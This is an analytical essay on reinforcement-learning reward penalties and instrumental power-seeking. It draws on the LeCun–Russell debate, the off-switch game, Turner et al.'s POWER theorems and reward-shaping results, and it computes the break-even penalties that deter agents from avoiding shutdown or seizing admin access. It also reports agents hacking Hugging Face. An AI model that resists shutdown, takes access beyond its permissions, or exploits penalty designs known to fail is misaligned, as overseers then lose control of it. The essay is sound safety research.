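# Can per-step penalties outweigh long-horizon incentives toward power acquisition?

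## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its actions with a number, called a reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some actions, such as taking control of more computers or blocking the off switch, can raise a system's rewards for a long time afterwards. Developers can discourage such actions with a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward at the step where the action happens. Whether a penalty at one step can outweigh a lasting benefit depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how trained systems turn out. Several well-known AI researchers publicly debated a version of this problem in 2019 but did not work out the arithmetic.

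### The 2019 exchange

In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, published the opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't determine them, so a machine that did not evolve by natural selection has no survival instinct or urge to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, joined the discussion that followed. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

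Russell answered with a toy model. An agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best plan includes pressing the button because it cannot deliver coffee once it has been switched off, even though nobody gave it hatred or a love of power. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.

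LeCun accepted Russell's logic but denied that anyone would build such a robot. He wrote that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once the coffee arrives. He argued that the behaviours that worried Russell were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that only a very foolish designer would leave those terms out, which would be like building a car without brakes. Designers could add new terms when unforeseen misbehaviour appeared, much as legislators do for people and companies. As fallbacks, he added that machines remain open to physical attack and that a specialised second machine could neutralise a rogue one.

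Zador objected to the word "optimal". Outside the toy model, attacking people invites retaliation, so the plan carries a risk that Russell had left out. Russell replied that his claim was about the model as he had defined it, which is fair, though he thereby conceded that the answer changes once the action carries a penalty. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, saw the dispute as a question of whether people can close the gap between the objective they write and what they value. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. He added later that smarter agents find it easier to exploit whatever gap remains.

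Russell and LeCun can both be right here, because they were discussing different objectives. Russell's rewards only coffee, while LeCun's also penalizes misbehavior, so the best plan under LeCun's objective depends on whether the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by misbehaving. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 in 100 chance of switching the agent off. Pressing the button to prevent this adds 0.01 to the expected reward, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough to make it a bad idea. LeCun's confidence looks reasonable in this case, but less so for an agent with years of errands ahead of it, since a single press of the button protects all of them. Nobody in the thread gave a figure for how large the penalty must be, which leaves open whether designers can make it that large.

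Russell had already encountered the question in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote. The paper models a robot that can act at once and bypass human oversight, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. If the robot treats the human as a random event that lets the action through with probability p, waiting yields on average p times the action's value, while bypassing yields all of it. The robot therefore bypasses the human whenever the action has positive value and p is below 1. The paper's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what the human wants, so that a press of the off switch gives the robot useful information. The paper mentions "imposing a cost" on the robot for disabling the switch only in a list of complications left for future work.

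There is some evidence that designers who include safety penalties can make them far too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher total. The researchers then calculated how often a car would have to crash before each function scored staying parked above driving. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. One function came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, and these were all research projects, so the result is weak evidence about cars on the road.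 But it is a reason to doubt that competent designers will reliably get the size of a safety penalty right. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

If the collision penalty is very large, a car can learn early in training, when it still drives badly, that the best thing to do is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. A workable penalty may therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one, at least during training.

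LeCun has kept to his view. In 2025 he was still advocating "objective-driven AI", with hardwired guardrails that run from subservience to humans down to rules like "Don't run people over", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He may well be right about those incidents, but a sandbox restricts a system without changing its objective, so his diagnosis does not help settle whether per-step penalties are large enough to outweigh long-horizon incentives toward power acquisition.

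### Decision processes, return and horizon

Russell's toy model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward at each step. In the coffee example, a state would record where the robot is, whether the human can still intervene, and whether the coffee has arrived. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

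The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. With gamma at 0.9, it has less than 0.01%. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and Russell's claim about the button concerns optimal policies.

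Discounting qualifies that claim a little. If pressing the button takes a step, the coffee arrives one step later and, at a gamma of 0.99, is worth 1% less. Pressing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a switch-off is above 1%. Russell's "however small" holds when pressing the button takes no time and carries no penalty.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it as proportional to the time a reward takes to lose half its weight, which is about 69 steps when γ is 0.99. The same factor determines the return from a constant reward: an agent that collects R at every step forever has a return of R/(1 − γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a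 reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, where the return is 10. If γ is 0.99, the return is 100.

That conversion is why the horizon matters for penalties. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, with gamma at 0.99, and acquiring a resource would raise its earnings to 1.1 per step from the following step onwards. The extra 0.1 is small compared with the reward at any single step, but it recurs. The break-even penalty, at which acquiring the resource and leaving it alone give the same return, must therefore offset the total discounted value of all the later gains.

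The effective horizon differs from the length of the episode. A task that always stops after 20 steps offers 20 steps of reward whatever the value of gamma. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates tasks of fixed length, tasks that end on reaching a terminal state, and discounted tasks that continue indefinitely. LeCun's remark that the robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee assumes that the episode ends with the delivery. The two ideas are connected if 1 − γ is read as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An agent with a gamma of 0.99 then has a 1% chance of stopping at every step and lasts 100 steps on average.

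### What counts as power, and how a penalty charges for it

Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals from a given state. Theorists define it precisely by averaging over many possible reward functions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources and to defend itself against interference, both of which count as acquiring power.

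A tenant who secretly copies the building's master key has acquired power in this sense. The key opens the boiler room, the roof and the neighbours' flats, so it is useful for almost anything the tenant might later want to do. Similarly, a software agent asked to clean up one database table might create an administrator account for itself. The account may speed up the cleaning, but it also gives the agent access to every other table and still works next week. In both cases, acquiring the access takes only a moment but the access lasts, which is why the timing of the penalty matters so much.

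A one-off penalty applies only at the step where the agent acquires the power, like fining a tenant once for copying a key. A holding penalty applies at every step while the agent has the power, like fining the tenant every day until they return the key. The one-off penalty has to outweigh all the future benefit of the power, whereas the holding penalty recurs alongside that benefit. The holding penalty also gives the agent a continuing reason to give up the power, which the one-off penalty doesn't because the agent has already incurred it.

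A proportional penalty grows with the amount of power gained or held, and it can take either timing. Driving research uses similar forms of penalty for bad driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a fixed, hand-set collision penalty with one that rises with the car's speed at impact. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes speed penalties as "dense", meaning that they can recur from step to step without a rare event such as a crash.

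All of these assume that somebody can detect what should be penalized. Russell raised this in the 2019 thread with an analogy from economics. Governments can tax pollution because they can measure it fairly easily, but the harm from manipulating people's preferences is very hard to assess. Similarly, it is easier to spot an administrator account in a log than to detect influence over the person who reads the log.

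LeCun answered in 2019 that objectives would need a trainable part, so that people could teach a system to behave without writing every rule by hand. The main method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to favour the well-rated ones (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict such ratings. A penalty on acquiring power can then enter the reward through people's disapproval, without anyone writing it as a formula.

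### The objective and the trained system

For a given MDP, reward and penalty, the penalised objective favours restraint if a policy that acquires power has a lower penalised return than one that does not. Comparing the two returns requires no training run. Russell's coffee argument works this way, as does the calculation that exposed flaws in the driving rewards.

Whether a system trained on that objective shows restraint can be determined only from its behaviour, because training does not always produce the behaviour the objective favours. In the parked car example, the objective may favour careful driving over standing still, but training can still produce a car that stands still. Similarly, an objective may favour seizing an administrator account, but the trained agent may never do so because it never encountered the possibility during training. Or the penalty may be large enough for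 the objective to favour restraint, but the agent may still take the account in a situation that training never covered.

Researchers do not always distinguish a bad reward function from a learning algorithm's failure to maximise a decent one. Knox and colleagues complain that most of the driving papers they examined closely for added reward terms did not report return, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused frequent collisions.

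LeCun drew on the same distinction in 2019, when he objected that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. He wrote that developers trained systems on an objective in advance, and that the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. His claim about autonomy is weaker now, given what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. His point about objectives still has force, because a trained network can keep behaving as training shaped it to without computing any return.

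The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. If the objective favours taking the account, a better training algorithm will make the agent more likely to take it, so the developers have to change the penalty or the horizon. If the objective favours restraint and the agent takes the account anyway, doubling the penalty may have no effect, because the agent may never have incurred it in training.

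## Why power pays over long episodes and what penalty breaks even

Without a penalty, extra power can go unused, but it should not make an agent worse off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this as an inequality. If an agent keeps all its existing options at their previous values and gains new ones without giving up any reward, the best return it can attain rises or stays the same. A penalty works by making the agent give up reward for the new options. How large the penalty has to be depends on how much the agent would otherwise gain, and one of the best-known attempts to measure that gain starts from the 2019 debate.

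### POWER as a measure of what an agent could achieve

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked whether worries about power-seeking machines come merely from treating machines like people, as LeCun and Zador had suggested. To avoid tying power to one particular goal, they defined the power of a state in an MDP as the highest return an agent could get from that state, averaged over many randomly drawn reward functions. A state with a high average is useful for many different goals.

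Two adjustments turn this average into the measure they call POWER. They subtract the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because the average would otherwise tend to grow without limit as gamma approaches 1:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest return attainable from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average runs over reward functions.

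Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and collects the same reward at each step, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of the two rewards averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ makes POWER a per-step figure, so dividing by it recovers the total. When γ is 0.99, this multiplies POWER by 99. The two-option state's POWER exceeds shutdown's by only 1/6, but the difference over the whole future is 16.5, even though the reward at each step is at most 1. A one-off penalty of 16.5 would therefore cancel the average benefit of avoiding shutdown. For a particular goal, the benefit could be as high as 99, and for some goals it is negative because shutdown has the higher reward.

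POWER is a poor guide to the necessary penalty when the agent can acquire the power at any time. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step each way, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, which is a hundredth of the range when γ is 0.99. So an agent that can create and delete an administrator account whenever it likes has almost as much POWER before creating the account as after. But the penalty has to deter the agent from ever creating the account, and the agent may give up far more by never creating it than the difference in POWER suggests.

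### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward being shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues get around this by shuffling any given reward function so that the same rewards fall on different states.

A small environment illustrates the argument. The agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't leave either room once inside. Each room contains two places. On the right, the agent can stay in either place for as long as it likes, but on the left it can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it enters. Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a match on the right, where it also has additional options.

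Swapping the rewards of the matching places turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Each version that favours left has a different partner that favours right, so among the shuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. This is what "most" means in the theorem. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote that the side with more options cannot lose.

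The argument works for any gamma, but it requires one part of the environment to contain a copy of another, a condition that is hard to satisfy. Turner and colleagues cover many more environments by setting gamma to 1 and having the agent maximise its average reward over an unlimited future. Only where the agent ends up then matters. Shutdown is a single ending, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many, so avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive allows the agent to reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

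When gamma is 0, the agent cares only about the next step, so left and right are equally likely to be better if every state's reward comes from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes smoothly with gamma, so an action that strictly gains POWER at a gamma of 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They left the matching result, about which actions are *best* when gamma is near 1, for future work.

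A gamma of 1 is also the worst case for a one-off penalty. A single penalty of any finite size has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps, so it can't change which policies have the best average. A holding penalty still lowers the average because it recurs.

Moving to a state with more POWER can be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet north is best for only a third of reward functions. The northern state offers every long-run outcome available from the other state, plus one more. If that extra outcome has the highest reward, the agent should go north. In the other two-thirds of cases, the best outcome is reachable either way, and going north is a detour. An agent with a definite goal gains only from power that serves that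 goal, so a penalty has to outweigh only that gain.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similarly mixed verdict without assuming discounted rewards. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option's range includes all of another's and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither range contains the other. Predicting the choice then often requires knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks predictions get easier when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that expands its range in almost every direction.

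### Agents that are not optimal

These theorems assume that agents choose perfectly, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption. It considers any procedure that chooses based on settings, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if reshuffling the settings turns every choice from the first set into a choice from the second.

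Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is a Pac-Man game in which the agent can end with death, a cherry or an apple. The agent picks the ending with the highest value. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, it dies, but swapping death's value with either fruit's makes it survive. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead to death and four to survival. They prove a general version for two sets of outcomes. If every assignment of values that leads to the first set can be reshuffled in n distinct ways to lead to the second, then at least n times as many of the reshuffled assignments lead to the second set as to the first.

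The theorem also covers procedures that don't maximise anything, such as one that picks an ending at random or one that chooses death only if a setting between 1 and 6 equals 1. It does not cover a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings are.

Whether a trained system meets the condition depends on how well it explores during training. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing which items the reward function favours can't redirect it to the rest of the level. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it go for the sword.

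Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will be more retargetable, because an algorithm is more useful if people can train it for many tasks. They label part of the step from retargetability to real-world power-seeking as speculation, and they warn in a footnote that a trained system need not pursue the reward it was trained on, an objection Turner had raised separately. If they are right about better algorithms, that partly helps the case for penalties, because a training process that responds to changes in the reward should also respond when the change is a penalty.

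### What the theorems leave to the designer

Developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling them, and the philosopher David Thorstad bases one of his objections to the power-seeking theorems on this. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, which he calls "designer neutrality". He argues that learning what would happen if designers used no judgement shows, at most, that designers should use judgement.

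The objection is especially strong for penalties, because a penalty doesn't change the count. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, running normally, or running with an administrator account, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step. It will prefer the account. If developers subtract 5 from the account outcome, the rewards become 1, 2 and −2, and the agent prefers to run normally. If they subtract 5 from both running outcomes, the rewards become 1, −3 and −2, and the agent prefers shutdown. In all three cases, four of the six ways to shuffle the rewards among the outcomes make staying on optimal. Subtracting 5 million would give the same count, because shuffling moves the penalty onto other outcomes, including shutdown. So a theorem about most reward functions cannot show that a deliberately chosen penalty fails.

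Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not reward power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about designers that their theorems don't establish.

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem about shutdown is more explicit about this. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets it out, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to stop anyone pressing it. But Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent to the act of interfering, so that two histories that differ only in that act are equally good. A penalty for interfering violates this assumption, and an agent that prefers to stay on will then interfere only if the benefit exceeds the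 penalty.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues. The first is that they prove something much weaker than the conclusion people draw from it. Avoiding shutdown and keeping options open fall far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money is useful for almost anything, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

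His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave this network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. That may be true, in which case developers have an easy way to retire an agent. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally and treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

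The third objection is that shuffled versions of an agent's rewards don't affect what it does. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most shuffled versions of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them instead. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely for a capable system with reasonably good training, just as someone who helps an old lady across the road isn't merely lucky to lack a mugger's values.

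*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. A penalty during training might help by ruling out some of those goals, but only if the training includes situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour.

Thorstad's critique seems right that the theorems do not show that a particular well-designed system will seek power. It is weaker against the more modest claim that long-horizon objectives often reward power unless something offsets it. His own bank example fits that claim, since the money would be useful to him and he leaves it alone because his other values outweigh it. For an agent with a penalised reward, we can calculate whether the penalty outweighs the value of power.

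### The break-even penalty

Take the agent that earns 1 per step, or 1.1 per step from the step after it acquires power, with gamma at 0.99. If it never acquires the power, its return is 100. If it acquires the power now, it earns 1 at this step and 1.1 at every later one, which gives a return of 1 + 1.1 × 99 = 109.9. The gain is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so a one-off penalty must exceed 9.9. If d is the extra earnings per step, the general formula is:

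break-even one-off penalty = d × γ/(1 − γ)

With gamma at 0.999, the penalty must exceed 99.9. Each extra nine in gamma makes the break-even penalty about ten times larger. A penalty of 15 would leave a comfortable margin at a gamma of 0.99, but if developers later raised gamma to 0.999 without changing the penalty, it would offset less than a sixth of the gain.

The agent can't avoid the one-off penalty by waiting. Delay shrinks the gain and the penalty by the same factor, so if acquiring the power isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. Timing does matter when the episode has a fixed length, because the gain then depends on how many steps remain. With 20 steps left after the acquisition, the gain is about 1.8. A penalty of 5 deters the agent only when no more than about 70 steps remain, so it would fail early in a long episode and work near the end. Once no steps remain, as for LeCun's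 coffee robot after the delivery, any penalty is enough.

A holding penalty needs to exceed only 0.1 per step. The extra reward and the penalty arrive together, so discounting affects both equally, and 0.1 breaks even at any gamma and in episodes of any fixed length. At a gamma of 0.99 the penalty still adds up to the same 9.9, but developers can set it without knowing the horizon. They do still have to know roughly how much the power is worth per step. They also have to be able to tell at every step whether the agent has it, whereas for a one-off penalty they only have to notice the acquisition. All these figures assume perfect detection with no false alarms.

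Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved something close to the one-off result in 2015. In their model, which Thorstad restates, an agent moves resources between regions of a universe and cares about the state of any one region only up to some limit c. If the agent can gain more than c by stripping a region and using its resources elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The limit c works like a one-off penalty because it caps what the agent can lose, while the gains can accumulate over many steps. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and could choose a large number. The running example supports him as long as designers roughly know the horizon and the earnings per step.

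Pursuing power can also be risky, as Zador objected in 2019. Tarsney shows that an agent will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome in exchange for power that widens its options in every direction. In the running example, if a failed attempt leaves the agent with a return of 0, trying is worthwhile when the chance of failure is below 9.9/109.9, or about 9%. At a gamma of 0.999 the threshold is still about 9%, because an agent with a longer future has more to lose as well as more to gain. Retaliation that reduces the agent's return to 0 therefore deters it about equally well at both horizons, unlike a fixed one-off penalty.

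One of Thorstad's suggestions has the same useful property. He proposes multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. When this is applied to the whole return in the running example, acquiring power stops being worthwhile once the probability falls below about 91%, whether gamma is 0.99 or 0.999. However, the agent has to estimate the probability honestly and accurately.

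### Advantages that grow

So far the advantage has stayed at 0.1 per step. Some kinds of power grow, however. An agent can invest money to make more money, or use one computer it has broken into to break into others. Suppose the advantage starts at 0.1 and grows by 1% per step. Discounting makes each step count 1% less than the one before, and growth makes it worth 1% more, so the two almost cancel. If g is the growth rate, the total gain is:

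gain = d × γ/(1 − γ(1 + g))

With gamma at 0.99 and g at 0.01, the gain is 0.099/0.0001 = 990, or about 1,000, which is a hundred times the gain without growth. To break even, a constant holding penalty would have to rise by the same factor, from 0.1 to 10 per step.

Slightly faster growth makes the problem much worse. Once γ(1 + g) reaches 1, the later gains no longer shrink, and their sum diverges. At a gamma of 0.99 this happens when growth reaches about 1.01% per step. No constant penalty, whether one-off or holding, is then large enough, because any constant penalty has a finite discounted total while the gain has no limit. Longer horizons lower the growth rate at which this happens:

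| Gamma | Break-even one-off penalty, no growth | Break-even holding penalty, no growth | Growth per step at which no constant penalty suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.01% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.10% |

A proportional penalty can still work because it grows with the agent's power. Suppose each unit of power, such as one computer, adds 0.1 per step to the agent's reward. A holding penalty of more than 0.1 per unit per step then outweighs that gain on every step, however many units the agent has and however fast the number grows. At a gamma of 0.99, a one-off penalty of more than 9.9 per unit also works, provided the agent incurs it for every new unit, including those it gains through growth.

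This relies on measuring the right thing. If developers count computers and the agent learns to earn more from each one, its earnings can outgrow the penalty even if the count stays the same. Some units may also be worth more than others. If the first computer adds 0.1 per step and the tenth adds only 0.02, a penalty of 0.05 per computer will limit how many the agent takes but won't stop it from taking the first. To keep the agent from taking any, the penalty per unit has to exceed what the most valuable unit adds.

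If the reward has a maximum and γ is below 1, the advantage of acquiring power is bounded, so some finite penalty is always enough to outweigh it. Turner and colleagues show that an agent's visits to all states, with later visits discounted by γ, always add up to 1/(1 − γ). A policy can only change how those visits are distributed among states. Acquiring power can therefore raise the reward at each later step by at most the gap between the maximum reward and what the agent would otherwise earn, so the total discounted gain can't exceed that gap times γ/(1 − γ).

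Suppose the agent in the running example can never earn more than 2 per step, which is 1 more than it earns now. At a gamma of 0.99, no kind of power can then be worth more than 99. If its advantage starts at 0.1 and grows by 2% per step, the total gain would be infinite without the maximum. With the maximum, the advantage stops growing after about 117 steps and the total gain is about 52. A system that scores 1 for each completed task and 0 for each failure, and that already completes 95% of its tasks, can gain at most 0.05 per task on average. If each task takes one step, a one-off penalty of 5 is enough to outweigh that gain at a gamma of 0.99. The limit rises with the horizon, and at a gamma of 0.9999 the agent that can earn up to 2 per step could gain as much as 9,999.

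## When a penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

The break-even figures assume that a penalty is never returned. If developers penalise an agent for gaining power and return the penalty when it loses power, the total can come to zero however large the penalty is. A 1999 theorem by Stuart Russell and two co-authors shows when such a penalty has no effect on the best policy.

### The shaping theorem

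The theorem comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. These rewards can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

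Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. At each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent's reward changes by

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. The proof takes a few lines. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

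[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term except the last, so after T steps the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

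Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If an extra reward depends only on the state before a step, the action, and the state after it, and is not potential-based, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that potential-based terms remain the only additive ones that are always safe, even for designers with certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions.

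"Safe" here means that the extra reward leaves the original task's best policy unchanged, but developers want a penalty on power to change it. *IncentRL* (2026), which deliberately uses a penalty without the potential-based form, says that preserving the original policy is desirable if the designer's preferences are guidance, but not if they are an additional requirement. A limit on power is such a requirement. The converse guarantees only that a penalty of another form changes the best policy in *some* environment, which may not be the one the agent is in.

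### Charging for power and refunding it

Ng and colleagues were concerned with learning speed, so the application to power here is derived from their theorem. Let P(s) be the agent's power in state s, such as the number of administrator accounts it controls. If the potential is −βP(s), where β is the penalty per unit of power, the shaping term is −β[γP(s′) − P(s)]. This term penalizes the agent for gaining power and rewards it for losing power, with a correction for discounting.

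In the running example, suppose β is 1,000, about a hundred times the break-even penalty of 9.9. When the agent acquires the power, its reward falls by 990. At each later step where it keeps the power, its reward rises by 10, because γ × 1 − 1 is −0.01. These increases have a total discounted value of 10 × 99 = 990, which cancels the initial loss. If the agent gives the power up, it gets 1,000 at that step instead of the remaining increases, and the penalty's net effect is again zero. Acquiring the power is still worth 9.9, as it would be with no penalty.

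The penalty works like a deposit that a tenant pays for a master key, on which the landlord pays interest at the tenant's own discount rate. The deposit costs the tenant nothing in the long run, whatever its size. Likewise, if developers notice that the penalty isn't working and multiply β by ten, the best policy won't change.

The result holds whether P is a count of computers, Turner and colleagues' POWER, or a score from a trained network, provided that P depends only on the state and stays bounded. If power can grow faster than discounting shrinks it, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) need not vanish and the proof no longer applies.

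### Leaving out the discount correction

Developers who want to penalise gains in power would more naturally write −β[P(s′) − P(s)], without the discount factor gamma. Leaving out this kind of correction is common in reward design. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds that did not enforce the discount correction. They note that most reward shaping in practice uses hand-chosen bonuses for reaching subgoals.

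For a penalty on power, the omission helps. A little algebra splits the natural version into two parts:

−β[P(s′) − P(s)] = −β[γP(s′) − P(s)] − β(1 − γ)P(s′)

The first part is the shaping term, which does not change the best policy. The second is a holding penalty of β(1 − γ) for each unit of power the agent has after the step. In the deposit analogy, the landlord now returns the original sum without interest, and this penalty is the interest the tenant loses, which acts as rent.

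With β at 1,000 and gamma at 0.99, the rent is 10 per step, far more than the 0.1 the power brings in. The break-even value of β is 9.9, the same as for a one-off penalty without a refund. With the refund, though, it stays at 9.9 however long the agent keeps the power, because giving up the power early reduces the benefit and the total rent in the same proportion.

The rent shrinks as the horizon grows. If β is 20, the rent is 0.2 per step at a gamma of 0.99, which is enough to deter the agent, but only 0.02 at a gamma of 0.999, which is too little. At a gamma of 1 there is no rent, and the natural version is potential-based. A refundable charge is therefore weakest for agents with the longest horizons, which also have the most to gain from power. A holding penalty that developers set directly avoids this problem.

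*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the same β(1 − γ) weighting for a different purpose. The agent gets an extra reward, weighted by β(1 − γ) at each ordinary step and β at the final state, for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This discourages side effects such as breaking a vase that a later task might need. The ability to complete future tasks is a kind of power, so discouraging power acquisition would require reversing the sign of the extra reward.

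With the sign reversed, the final charge would be useful because an agent with one unit of power throughout an episode could not reduce its penalty by finishing early. It would lose β in total, whether the episode lasted 5 steps or 500. An ordinary holding penalty accumulates at every step, so the agent could reduce it by finishing early. Repeated per-step bonuses also accumulate, and Wang and colleagues warn that they can encourage an agent to put off finishing.

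### Charging without a refund

Developers can also subtract β from the reward for each unit gained and add nothing back for units lost. This penalty doesn't telescope, so an agent that repeatedly creates and deletes an administrator account incurs it each time it creates the account, just as the bicycle rider repeatedly collected extra reward.

The missing refund matters most for brief uses of power. In the running example, having the power for 20 steps is worth about 1.8. With β at 5, the penalty exceeds that gain if there is no refund. If the penalty is refunded without interest, the agent's net loss from it is only about 0.9, so the agent comes out ahead.

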